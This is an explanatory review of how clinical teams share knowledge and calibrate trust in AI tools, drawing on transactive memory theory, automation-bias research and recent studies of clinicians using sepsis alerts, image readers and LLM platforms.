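# Clinical teams working with AI: shared knowledge, trust and over-reliance on algorithmic advice

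## Transactive memory, automation bias and the AI tools clinicians use

Several professions usually care for a hospital patient at once, and no single clinician knows everything relevant to the case. Teams cope by dividing the knowledge among their members and sharing an awareness of who knows what, an arrangement psychologists call a transactive memory system (TMS). Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now hold some of the knowledge that clinical teams use. They read scans, warn that a patient may be getting worse, adjust bedside machines and answer medical questions in ordinary language.

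Transactive memory researchers study how people come to depend on one another's knowledge, first in couples and later in work teams. Automation researchers study how people come to depend on machines, and their field developed around cockpits and control rooms. Both groups study much the same act, in which a person accepts an answer without working it out again. Transactive memory researchers mostly treat that act as a gain in efficiency, while automation researchers have spent decades studying the accidents it can cause.

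### Wegner's theory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues described transactive memory in 1985, using couples as their model. A person who doesn't know where the candles are can find them in a blackout by asking a partner who does. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) compared this arrangement to a set of computers with separate memories, which can share what they store if each keeps a short, current record of what the others contain. In people, the equivalent of that record is the directory, which consists of each member's beliefs about who knows what. With a good directory, a person needs only a general idea of what a partner knows in detail.

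A TMS therefore consists of each member's memories and mental directory, and the exchanges between members that fill and use both. Wegner described these exchanges using psychologists' terms for individual memory. During encoding, the group settles who will take charge of new information, sometimes by open agreement and often by habit. During storage, that person keeps the detail while the others remember only whom to ask. During retrieval, someone who needs the information consults the directory, asks the holder and judges the answer. A useful answer strengthens the holder's directory entry, and a wrong one should weaken it.

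Wegner and colleagues observed that people start a directory of who knows what by guessing a stranger's knowledge from social categories such as age and sex. These entries improve as people get to know each other. Partners may agree that one of them will look after a subject, as when one spouse takes over the bills. They may infer expertise from what they learn about each other, or from their own ignorance, since almost anyone seems like an expert to a person who knows nothing about the subject. They also notice who had access to the information, because whoever took the phone call, spent longest on the matter or heard the latest news probably knows more.

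Wegner and colleagues tested the effect of assigning areas of expertise to couples who already divided knowledge between themselves. They recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people stayed with their partners, and the rest worked with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences containing underlined items from seven subjects, including food, history and television. The experimenters told some pairs, chosen at random, that one member was the expert on certain subjects and the other on the rest. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, each person worked alone to write down what they remembered. A pair's score was the number of items that at least one of them recalled.

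| Average items recalled per pair | No subjects assigned | Subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Couples remembered more than pairs of strangers did, except when the experimenters assigned each partner topics to remember, in which case they remembered less. The couples already had a shared sense of who knew what. Partners agreed on which of them was the greater expert in an average of 5.52 of the seven topics, compared with 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance. Wegner and colleagues had predicted that the assigned plan would interfere with the couples' usual division of labor. Each partner would follow the plan only part of the time, so both might learn some items and neither would learn others.

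The couples' advantage in the unassigned condition was slight, and Wegner and colleagues called it not particularly robust. The reversal under assignment was statistically clearer. Hewitt and Roberts (2015), in *Transactive memory systems scale for couples*, objected that tasks based on lists of facts usually have one correct answer and cover a handful of school subjects, whereas couples use each other's knowledge to handle complicated decisions. Still, the experiment gives hospitals some reason for caution about telling an established team which member or machine will be the expert on each subject.

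### How researchers measure a transactive memory system

Most field researchers use Lewis's (2003) questionnaire rather than a memory test. *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field* describes its development with 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. Team members rate how far they agree with 15 statements, five for each of three signs that a TMS is at work. The sample statements below come from *Using the Conceptual Framework for Examining Sport Teams to Understand Group Dynamics*, which used a Spanish version of the scale with professional soccer players.

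- Specialization means that members hold different expertise. Sample statement: "Different team members are responsible for expertise in different areas."
- Credibility means that members trust one another's expertise. Sample statement: "I am comfortable accepting procedural suggestions from other team members."
- Coordination means that members put their knowledge together smoothly. Sample statement: "Our team has very few misunderstandings about what to do."

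The three signs are related but distinct. Hewitt and Roberts adapted the scale for couples, gave it to 397 people and compared statistical models of the answers. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, a model with three traits under one general trait scored 0.98, compared with 0.59 for a model with a single trait. The scale fits some settings better than others. *Perceived Subgroups, TMS, and Team Performance* dropped five of the 15 statements because they fitted poorly with the rest.

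Interpreting a high score is harder. Lewis and Herndon (2011) listed the relation between TMS measures and the TMS concept among the field's unsettled issues. Answers about credibility record whether team members believe one another, but those beliefs can be mistaken. Some researchers therefore examine the directory more directly, by checking whether members agree about who knows what and whether they are right. Checking that they are right becomes pressing when the directory includes software.

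### Shared knowledge in an intensive care unit

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 70 is on a ventilator in an intensive care unit (ICU) with severe pneumonia, and her kidneys have begun to fail. Her nurse has been at the bedside since seven in the morning and knows that the patient panics whenever her sedation is reduced. The nurse has also heard the daughter say that her mother would hate to live on a machine. The pharmacist knows that the antibiotic dose, which suited yesterday's kidney function, is now too high. The resident, a doctor in training who runs the day's work, has the overnight blood results and the kidney specialists' advice. The attending, the senior physician who is responsible for the decisions, has seen hundreds of similar pneumonias and can judge how this one is likely to progress.

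Nobody on this team needs to know all of it. When the attending considers a trial without the ventilator, she or he knows to ask the nurse. When the laboratory reports worse kidney function, the resident tells the pharmacist, who recalculates the dose. This fails if the resident assumes that the pharmacist sees every result, while the pharmacist assumes that the resident will call about the important ones. It also fails if the nurse never repeats the daughter's remark and nobody thinks to ask.

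Kruser, Solomon and colleagues (2023) found similar failures in real teams at two academic medical centers in the American Midwest. *Impact of Interprofessional Teamwork on Aligning Intensive Care Unit Care with Patient Goals* is based on ten focus groups and eight interviews with 70 people: 59 clinicians and other staff from nine professions (not including pharmacists), nine relatives who made decisions for ICU patients, and two former patients. The study focused on one kind of knowledge, what the patient wants from treatment.

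Some unexpected members of the care team learn what patients want. Respiratory therapists spend long stretches at the bedside giving breathing treatments, and families tell them what the patient would think of the ventilator. Occupational therapists make patients get up and move, and some patients tell them they have had enough and want to go home. Physicians guide the plan of care but are seldom in the room for long. One relative recalled that an attending's influence reached the hallways, but that the attending was never really present at the bedside.

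The teams had formal channels that worked well for sharing information about organ function and drug doses, chiefly the electronic health record and the daily rounds where the professions meet. But they relied on side conversations to share the patient's wishes. Staff rarely wrote these down, and a nurse described remembering such information for three shifts, after which it was gone. Notes that did reach the record got lost among the others. The patient's wishes came last on rounds, and one unit's script listed them at the bottom, under "additional concerns."

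Informal exchange depends heavily on who feels able to talk. A chaplain said it took courage to bring a physician something important about a patient's goals. Staff weighed information by the profession and reputation of the person offering it, and several admitted withholding what they knew from colleagues they thought clumsy with families. Rotation also disrupted the exchange, because people took undocumented knowledge with them when they left. A new attending could change the plan abruptly, which distressed relatives and staff, although participants also described newcomers who broke a deadlock.

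The study has important limits. Kruser and colleagues had collected the interviews for a different project and noticed the resemblance to transactive memory only while coding them, so no interviewer asked about it. The two former patients remembered little of how the team worked, and the researchers did not measure whether better sharing of knowledge led to better care. Still, the study's account of where knowledge is held and how it gets lost is detailed and believable. It follows from this account that an AI tool that works from the health record has no access to what team members tell each other in the corridor.

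### Automation bias and its relatives

In Hewitt and Roberts's questionnaire, agreeing with the statement "When my partner provides information, I want to double-check it for myself" counts against credibility. Between people who know each other's strengths, little double-checking is a sign that the transactive memory system works, but when the partner is a machine, the same habit is called automation bias.

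Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a physician prescribes a blood thinner because software has misread a heart tracing as an irregular rhythm. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a team overlooks an infection because no alert appeared. Omission errors are harder to notice afterwards because there is no record of bad advice.

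Complacency is reduced attention to a system that has worked well so far. Unlike automation bias, which appears in the decision, complacency appears in the monitoring that should come before the decision, and it can exist before anything has gone wrong. A radiologist who looks less carefully at scans because the software was right on the last 500 is complacent even if the software is right again today.

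Engineers had terms for these problems well before hospitals bought AI. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, and found that trust, mental workload and risk all influence it. They defined misuse, which implies no bad intent, as relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the opposite fault, which Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, described as under-use. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

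Studies of advice use the corresponding terms over-reliance, which means following advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that one should have followed. Suppose, though, that a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a clinician has no independent way to tell which five are wrong. Following it every time will produce five errors, but any other policy might produce more. Each of the five looks like over-reliance in hindsight, but that description is fair only if the clinician had something better to go on, such as a symptom the software could not register or a known weakness of the tool on that type of patient.

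### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on clinical AI depends on distinguishing trust from reliance, which are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude of expecting an adviser to help in a situation where one could come to harm if it does not. Reliance is a person's behavior in response to the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it, but they can observe reliance, for instance by comparing a clinician's judgment before and after the advice arrives.

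Clinicians' trust in a tool can differ from their reliance on it. An exhausted resident may doubt a risk score but follow it anyway, because there is no time to do otherwise or because ignoring it would require a written justification. A consultant may think highly of a tool but never open it because it takes six clicks. So healthy skepticism reported in a survey is weak evidence of whether clinicians will catch the tool's next mistake.

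The usual aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how accurate the adviser is on the kind of case at hand. People calibrate their trust in colleagues too. The nurses in Kruser and colleagues' study distinguished between a seasoned colleague and a first-rotation resident. Calibrating trust means keeping each entry in the directory's credibility column accurate, which takes more than a general feeling that a colleague or a tool is good.

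### What AI tools put into a team

Whether a machine can belong to a transactive memory system depends partly on how the term is defined. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, extended the theory to mixed groups of people and machines, in which AI can support the group's memory, attention and reasoning. They distinguished assistive AI, which supports one person's thinking, from coach AI, which nudges the group, and diagnostic AI, which monitors the group's behavior and does not diagnose patients. They did not claim that machines are their users' peers. An AI system's goals, which may include profit, come from designers who are not part of the team.

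Nearly all the AI in hospitals is assistive in this sense, so it is more useful for a clinical team to sort the tools by what they contribute and by whether the clinician or the tool starts the exchange.

**Image readers** analyze X-rays, scans, microscope slides or photographs of skin, and typically produce a mark on the image, a probability of disease or a draft report. They duplicate expertise the team already has, so a radiologist or pathologist can check the same image and disagree, though checking uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. A clinician who relies on the tool too much may act on a false mark, which is a commission error, or miss a tumor it left unmarked, which is an omission error.

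**Alerts and risk scores** run in the background, using vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the health record. A typical one estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns the nurse or physician when the estimate passes a threshold, without anyone having to ask. The warning helps a busy team as much by showing where to look as by adding knowledge. Staff who see too many false alarms because the threshold is low begin to dismiss all warnings, while a high threshold leads staff to start taking the absence of a warning as reassurance. Clinicians also cannot check a score as directly as a marked image, because the score combines many measurements into one number.

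**Self-adjusting devices** go further by carrying out decisions themselves. Some ventilators adjust their support from breath to breath, and some insulin pumps change the dose as blood sugar changes. The clinician sets targets and limits, then supervises. The team sees each decision after the device has acted, with whatever reasons the display shows, and the characteristic danger is complacency. Bienefeld and colleagues used an AI-run ventilator to study teams in a simulated ICU.

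**Large language models (LLMs)**, such as ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. A clinician starts by typing a question, and the answer depends partly on what the clinician thought to include. Unlike a scan reader, an LLM has no single specialty. It will answer questions about drug interactions, a rare skin disease or the wording of a letter to an insurer in much the same fluent style, whether the answer is right or wrong. A TMS's directory matches sources to subjects, so a source that covers every subject is hard to enter in it.

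### Who consults AI, and about what

Clinicians have taken to LLM-based tools very quickly. The best figures come from researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, who examined two and a half years of activity on OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Their data covered 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026), the platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The clinicians in the study submitted 270 million queries over that period, an average of about 284 each. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, contrasted this rapid uptake with that of electronic health records, which hospitals adopted slowly and largely after government regulation.

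The researchers used an LLM to sort the queries. Clinical decision-making accounted for 51.9 percent, with treatment and management prominent, and diagnosis for 13.9 percent. These clinicians asked what to do next more often than they asked for a diagnosis, although much of the public argument about medical AI concerns whether it can diagnose better than a doctor. The figures cover one platform and three professions, so they leave out clinicians who use general chatbots, as well as most bedside nurses, pharmacists and therapists. They also do not show what the clinicians did with the answers or how the patients fared.

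Physicians' habits with AI at home may carry over to work. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026), a survey of 1,685 physicians, 77 percent said they used AI in their private lives at least once a week, including 35 percent who used it daily, and 12 percent said they never did. The association expanded the survey's list of professional uses from 15 to 17 to keep up with new technology.

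Jena highlighted that clinicians in the OpenEvidence data often ask about fields outside their own. This is how a transactive memory system is supposed to work, with people consulting others about what they do not know. A cardiologist with a question about a rash might otherwise have telephoned a dermatologist. But the cardiologist is also poorly placed to notice a wrong answer about a rash because, as Wegner and colleagues remarked, almost anyone seems expert on a subject one knows little about. If clinicians consult AI most readily where they are least able to check it, they must rely on knowing in advance which subjects the tool handles well to guard against error.

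## How a team learns what the AI knows

A team benefits from knowing in advance which cases an AI tool handles well. In a hypothetical example, a physician and an AI assess the same patients, whose cases fall into two equally common types. The physician does better on one type and the AI on the other.

| Policy | First type | Second type | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the physician | 90% right | 60% right | 75% right |
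| Always follow the AI | 70% right | 95% right | 82.5% right |
| Follow the physician on the first type and the AI on the second | 90% right | 95% right | 92.5% right |

Because the types are equally common, each overall figure is the average of the two before it. Choosing the adviser by case type beats the AI alone by ten percentage points, although neither adviser has improved. A team that knew only the overall figures would follow the AI every time and lose those ten points.

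The gain depends on an accurate directory. A team that had the two entries reversed would be right in 65 percent of cases, which is worse than always following either adviser. Most teams would fall in between. If a team picks the better adviser with probability *p* on both types of case, its accuracy is 65 + 27.5*p* percent, so it must pick correctly more than about 64 percent of the time to do better than always following the AI. Hospitals can turn a table like this into rules for assigning cases, but someone must first measure how accurate each adviser is on each type of case.

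Clinicians seldom have such a table for the tools they use. They piece together an entry from training, labels, what colleagues say, past cases and the confidence the tool displays.

### Where the entry comes from

Staff learn what the developers built the tool to do from a product label or a training session. They may learn that a sepsis alert is meant for adults, so nobody should rely on it in a children's ward. They do not learn how well it works on their own hospital's patients, or which adults it handles badly. A label for the AI in the example could truthfully give its accuracy as 82.5 percent, but a team that read it would have no reason to treat the two types of case differently.

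Vague labeling can also weaken trust later. Gupta and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review of trust in AI, reported that an AI agent's appearance and voice affect only first impressions. Even users who start with a very favorable view typically lose trust, particularly when nobody has explained what the agent can do and it then performs worse than they expected.

Wegner and colleagues observed that people also guess a stranger's knowledge from social categories. "AI" can work as a category in the same way. Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026), in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, followed 42 undergraduates who used a small language model in a data visualization course. The researchers chose a weak model partly because students would notice its mistakes. After seeing it invent things, one student generalized from that model to others and concluded that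 bigger models must be worse, although the researchers considered large commercial models more capable.

Colleagues can tell a newcomer things about an AI tool that its label omits. A nurse may warn, for example, that the alert goes off whenever a patient comes back from surgery. But the newcomer cannot tell how many cases the warning is based on. People retell dramatic failures more often than uneventful successes, and three colleagues with the same story may all have heard it from one person. Rank also distorts reports, as it did in the ICUs that Kruser and colleagues studied, so an attending's passing impression of a tool may count for more than a nurse's months of using it.

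A colleague's recommendation can lead people to trust an AI without teaching them much about what it can do. Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025), in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, studied MobileCoach, a software platform for health chatbots. One of its chatbots, MAX, coached asthma patients aged 10 to 15 and involved their parents and health professionals. Health professionals had to take part when patients started with MAX in order to create trust in it, and one doctor said it would otherwise be like a black box. Such an introduction gives a family a reason to use the chatbot, but it would be more useful if it also explained that MAX could run nearly all of the conversation, while asthma experts had to judge the videos in which children showed how they inhaled their medicine.

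Experience with past cases is the most direct evidence, because it concerns the team's own patients. Its main weakness is missing feedback. A radiologist may never hear whether a shadow that the software did not flag turned out to be cancer. When a sepsis warning leads to immediate antibiotics, nobody finds out what would have happened without them.

Clinicians may also misjudge the AI when they have seen only a few cases. In the invented example, the AI is right in only 70 percent of cases of the first type, but a clinician who sees five such cases has about a one-in-six chance of seeing it get all five right (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A clinician who saw this could reasonably conclude that the AI is excellent.

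Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) noted in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that trust can drop sharply after a person sees an AI make an error, though obvious errors sometimes help people calibrate their trust over time. Many students in the study by Islam and colleagues said they had at first accepted fluent answers, then grew more careful after finding made-up information and omissions. They could recognize these mistakes because they had lecture notes and datasets to check the answers against. A cardiologist asking about a rash has less to check against, so hospitals need to test whether clinicians notice when a tool is failing.

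Of these sources, only the tool's own statements of confidence can change from one patient to the next. An image reader may attach a probability to each finding, and an LLM may write that it is unsure. Probability scores are well calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that it is right in 80 percent of the cases it scores at 80 percent. Even a well-calibrated score can be useless for deciding whom to follow. If the AI in the example reported 82.5 percent confidence on every case, the score would match its overall accuracy, but clinicians couldn't use it to tell which of the two types of case the AI handles better.

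Poorly calibrated confidence is worse, and it tends to occur where a warning would help most. Gonzalez and colleagues pointed out that AI systems may fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and that language models can present outdated information confidently. They also noted that a system's later explanations of its answers may be misleading. Gupta and colleagues suggested that an AI agent could earn trust by indicating whether a task is within its established abilities. That would be useful, but the agent would need to detect when a task is beyond those abilities.

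### When the software changes

A colleague's knowledge usually changes slowly, and the rest of the team can see some of the reasons, such as a course or a long absence. A developer can replace the model behind an AI tool overnight without changing the tool's name or screen. The cases the team remembers and the stories its members tell are then about a version that no longer exists.

Suppose an update makes the AI in the example right in 95 percent of cases of the first type and 85 percent of the second. Its overall accuracy rises from 82.5 to 90 percent, so the developer can fairly announce an improvement. But a team that keeps to its old directory, with the physician deciding the first type and the AI the second, now gets 87.5 percent right, down from 92.5, because the AI has become less accurate on the cases the team leaves to it. Following the AI on every case would raise the team's accuracy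 only to 90 percent, still lower than before the update.

Gonzalez and colleagues recommended that people adjust their reliance on a tool to its current performance. Their paper synthesizes other research and contains no data on how well people do this. A sensible precaution is for teams to record a version and date with whatever they believe about a tool, and to treat a major update somewhat like the arrival of a new colleague. Hospitals can do this only if developers announce their updates.

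### People learn about the AI, which seldom learns about them

Members of a human team keep track of what the others know. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, asked what happens to this mutual awareness when one of the partners is a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT. They interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly used such tools for tasks such as writing, programming and finding information, 11 of them daily or almost daily. They did not specifically recruit clinicians, although one participant with a background in psychology described pasting notes from diagnostic conversations into the AI.

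The participants had a fairly clear idea of what the AI was good for, but it could take account of a participant's background only after they had described it, and only within that conversation. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again," one said. Colleagues remembered what the participant worked on and could start from there.

People therefore did nearly all the coordinating. They decided when to consult the AI, supplied the documents and judged its output. Participants compared the relationship to that of a boss and an employee, or called the AI an assistant or a service provider. The AI only reacted to what participants gave it and, unlike a colleague, didn't raise questions or objections unprompted.

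Participants' trust varied by task, as it should in a good directory. They were comfortable letting the AI improve the wording of text whose content they had already checked, but they were suspicious of facts it supplied and verified them. They treated human sources differently. One participant accepted what a supervisor said because the supervisor was "much, much smarter." That may often be reasonable, but it relies on the supervisor's general ability rather than their record on the question at hand. In a hospital, a resident who would check a chatbot's answer might accept the same answer from an attending who had got it from the chatbot.

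Meske and colleagues argued that transactive memory theory predicts that people will drop an unreliable source. Because their participants kept using the AI and checked its work, the researchers proposed that directory entries for AI carry "trust markers" that prompt verification. This fits the interviews, but such markers are probably not unique to AI, since clinicians also distinguish between experienced and inexperienced colleagues. The interviews were also short, averaging 29 minutes, and recorded what people said they did, so someone who reported always checking an AI's facts may check fewer of them when busy.

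Some chatbots can now remember information about a user between conversations, which weakens part of this finding. A tool that remembers that its user is a kidney specialist can skip the basics without a reminder. Meske and colleagues did not test such tools, so how much memory changes the relationship is unknown. Part of the asymmetry would probably remain, because memory alone does not give a tool initiative, and a record of one user's interests does not show who on the team knows what, such as that the night nurse has spoken to the patient's daughter.

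MobileCoach shows that designers can deliberately provide both. MAX stored which relative was supervising each child, told the child when to involve that person and texted the relative a request. Hopf and colleagues began their project in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The one-sidedness that Meske's participants described is therefore better understood as a property of the products they used than as a limit of AI in general. MAX's directory was small, though, and covered only the roles its designers had foreseen.

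### Four proposals for extending the theory

Wegner distinguished transactive memory, in which people rely on one another to remember things, from external memory, such as notebooks and files. An AI tool does not fit neatly into either category. Hopf and colleagues proposed an extended theory, the Transactive Intelligent Memory System, in which the same tool can belong to either. People use it as external memory when it cannot handle the full complexity of a task, and include it in the team's transactive memory when it performs the task at least as well as a person would.

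The evidence comes from 483 pages of interviews, study reports and other documents about MAX and a second chatbot, PEACH, which coached adults who wanted to change a personality trait. MAX was involved in 99.5 percent of the 15,152 conversational turns with patients in the asthma program, and a health professional in only 74. Where the software offered only a few fixed replies, or stored a goal and returned it, people used it much like a database. Hopf and colleagues also proposed that such agents hold something like the tacit knowledge of an experienced worker. For example, a model may distinguish one sleeper's cough from another's by rules that nobody can readily interpret.

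Classifying a tool task by task is useful because a team can then treat it as an expert on some questions and as a store of information on others. But people can act only on what they believe a tool can do. If those beliefs are wrong, the team's transactive memory may include a weak tool and leave out a strong one. The share of turns that MAX handled shows how much the designers had automated, but it is little evidence of how good the conversations were. Several of the strongest descriptions of MAX as a team member also came from researchers who worked on the project.

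Gupta and colleagues set a more demanding standard in their research program, COHUMAIN (Collective Human-Machine Intelligence). They posed four problems for any group of people and AI systems: how members come to understand one another's goals and beliefs, how they learn what the others know and can do, how they keep their goals aligned as circumstances change, and how they keep their knowledge coordinated as circumstances change. All four apply in both directions, so a tool that people understand well but that has no model of them solves only part of the problem.

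They also suggested that AI could help people learn who knows what faster, or connect someone who needs a skill with someone who can teach it. But in earlier work, two of the researchers found that a digital dashboard of members' knowledge and specialties harmed both shared thinking and performance in teams small enough to keep track without it.

The complementarity framework that Gonzalez and colleagues published in 2026 shares two authors with COHUMAIN but focuses more on design. In this framework, the AI stores, retrieves and cross-references knowledge and maps expertise across the team, while people vet the sources, interpret unusual cases and add what they know from practice. Under the framework, designers should also show where each piece of information came from, which would help with confident but outdated answers. The dashboard result is a reason for caution about the expertise maps.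 An ICU whose staff rotate every few weeks might still benefit from such a map, because its members have less chance to learn for themselves who knows what, but this has not been tested.

In *Cultural Variations in Human-AI Partnership* (2026), Akgun and Toker introduced the TMS-GenAI, a questionnaire that adapts the usual signs of a transactive memory system to a person's work with generative AI and adds questions about the person's own thinking and memory. They gave it to 437 people in Türkiye and 476 in the United States. Answers about respondents' own abilities had a similar structure in both countries, but answers about teamwork with the AI did not. Akgun and Toker describe this work as a first phase and the questionnaire as not yet a validated scale.

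Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, then gave students a 27-item version of the questionnaire and analyzed 891 responses. The credibility questions formed a distinct factor, meaning that answers to them varied together and separately from the rest. The specialization and coordination questions merged into a single factor. The researchers also asked whether students had critically evaluated the AI's output during an academic task. Their answers had practically no correlation with credibility (r = 0.027) and a small positive correlation with dividing and coordinating the work (r = 0.173).

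Students who found the AI credible were thus about as likely as the others to say that they had evaluated its work. This finding offers little reassurance, because the students reported their own behavior by answering a yes-or-no question and then naming the tactics they had used. It also differs somewhat from a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, which Akgun and Toker summarized. In that survey, people who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a particular task reported less critical thinking about it. A general question about credibility may miss what happens on a particular task, which is what clinicians need to know. The questionnaire also records only one person's beliefs about a tool, so it cannot show whether a clinical team shares them.

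### Is credibility the right word for trust in a machine?

All four proposals assume that transactive memory theory can accommodate an AI, which some researchers doubt. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, considered it unclear whether teams of people and AI can develop a transactive memory system. Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Joins the Team!*, objected more specifically to applying the theory's concept of credibility to AI. They used the theory to survey 152 software professionals who worked with AI tools, but deliberately measured only specialization and coordination. They argued that credibility is by definition a judgment about the reliability of human teammates, while trust in an AI is a different concept with its own literature, so a study that combines the two confuses them.

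One reply is that an AI's credibility can be measured and changes with how people work with it. Islam and colleagues randomly assigned their students to three ways of using the same small model. Some had to work out their own approach before consulting it, some could consult it at any time but had to evaluate its output, and the rest used it freely. All the students answered an adapted transactive memory questionnaire at the start, middle and end of the course.

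At the end, after adjustment for students' starting scores, credibility scores averaged 5.65 among those who thought first, 6.22 among those who had to evaluate and 6.60 among those with free use. Only the difference between thinking first and free use was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Specialization and coordination scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

So the credibility questions detected a real difference, though in a small sample. A questionnaire about trust in machines might have shown the same difference, so the result does not prove that credibility means the same thing for a chatbot as for a colleague. The students who thought first trusted the model less, but the researchers did not compare the scores with the model's accuracy, so this lower trust may or may not have been more appropriate.

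A better reply is that credibility in a directory helps a person decide whether to accept an answer or work it out again. A physician faces that decision whether the answer comes from a pharmacist or a program. The example of the two case types doesn't assume that the AI resembles a person. Annunziata and colleagues are still right that trust between people involves more. Gupta and colleagues noted that it rests on benevolence and integrity as well as competence, while research on trust in AI has dealt almost entirely with competence. The directory can include beliefs about competence in the same way for human and AI advisers, but beliefs about benevolence and integrity need separate treatment.

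It is harder to count an AI tool as a member of the team. If each member must have a record of who knows what, most clinical tools fail, since a sepsis score contains no such record. If people need only consult a source and judge its answers for it to count as a member, a textbook would qualify too. The choice of definition affects what a team expects when new information arrives. A pharmacist who has not heard about a patient's kidneys will ask, because drug doses are the pharmacist's responsibility. A sepsis score with a missing laboratory result may produce a number without it. Unless the tool is designed to prompt for missing data, someone on the team has to know what it needs and make sure that it gets it.

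## Trust in a machine compared with trust in a colleague

Clinicians can trust a tool too much or too little even when the hospital has described it accurately. Transactive memory theory offers some guidance on how much to trust it, because credibility, one of the three signs of a transactive memory system, is trust in another member's expertise.

### What the theory predicts

Wegner and colleagues' theory makes claims about trust between people but no predictions about AI. Directory entries match people to subjects, so trust should be specific to a domain, and a partner's reliability about cars should not increase trust in their advice on cooking. Entries also change with use, so trust should grow with a good track record. Trust should also reduce checking, an assumption built into the TMS questionnaires.

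Applying these claims to software is an inference. If credibility works the same way for every source, clinicians would trust an AI and a colleague equally when their records on a subject are equally good. An error would lower trust mainly in similar cases. Clinicians would also stop checking a tool once they took its expertise for granted, which automation researchers would call complacency.

The theory does not specify how much trust should fall after a single error, but Laplace's rule of succession offers a benchmark. It estimates the chance that an adviser's next answer will be right as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of right answers so far and *n* is the total number of answers. If an adviser has been right nine times out of ten, the estimate is 83 percent, and one more error lowers it to 77 percent. With 90 right answers out of 100, the estimate is 89 percent, and one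 more error lowers it by less than one percentage point. A sharp loss of trust after an error is therefore reasonable when the record is short, as it is for any new tool.

The rule treats all cases alike, which works better for mistakes a colleague makes when tired than for software errors. A program that misreads one scan will probably misread similar scans, so its errors should count more when deciding whether to trust it on similar cases and less on other cases.

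### What a colleague provides besides an answer

*In AI we trust?*, a commentary on consultation in modern medicine, notes that physicians still rely heavily on specialists even though they have society guidelines, hospital protocols and reference guides such as UpToDate. Presumably they want something from a colleague that a reference guide lacks, and part of it may be evidence about how much to trust the answer.

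A kidney specialist who pauses, or asks to see the ultrasound first, lets the resident know that the case is hard. A careless opinion could also hurt the specialist's reputation with the resident, whom they will meet again. The resident can also ask for the specialist's reasons and notice if they are inconsistent.

A sepsis score shows no hesitation, can't answer follow-up questions and has no standing among colleagues to lose. An LLM can imitate hesitation, though not reliably, and will answer as many follow-up questions as people ask, but it can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. It also has no standing among colleagues to lose, although the company that sells it has a reputation at stake.

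Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* described an experiment on how fluent explanations affect diagnosis. Explanations written by an LLM improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, probably because they could test the explanation against what they already knew.

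### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers can measure how beliefs about an adviser affect people's ratings of advice by showing them the same advice and varying only who supposedly gave it. But a participant who reads one written recommendation cannot hear hesitation, ask questions or draw on past experience with the adviser. These experiments therefore measure people's initial trust based on a label such as "specialist" or "AI," and provide much less evidence about trust that builds over months of working together.

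The most relevant experiment for hospital teams is a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reported in October that these physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they thought the advice came from. The adoption rates matter more than the ratings because they concern reliance.

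In the theory's terms, "AI" and "specialist" started with about the same credibility. Equal adoption does not show that either source deserved that credibility. Researchers need to know how often physicians adopt good advice and how often bad to judge that.

In an experiment published in 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. As they explained in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, human experts had produced all the advice, but it was labeled as coming from either an AI or a fellow radiologist, and some of it was wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the other physicians did not. The radiologists' skepticism did little to protect them from wrong advice, which reduced diagnostic accuracy whatever its supposed source.

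The two experiments do not establish that physicians came to trust AI between 2021 and 2026. The internal and emergency physicians in the earlier experiment already showed no bias against the AI label. The faculty in the later one were judging the kind of advice that generalists seek from specialists, so they too were probably outside their main area of expertise. Gaube's radiologists, by contrast, were judging advice on their own subject. To find out whether specialists have changed their minds, researchers would need to give them advice in their own field, such as cardiology advice for cardiologists.

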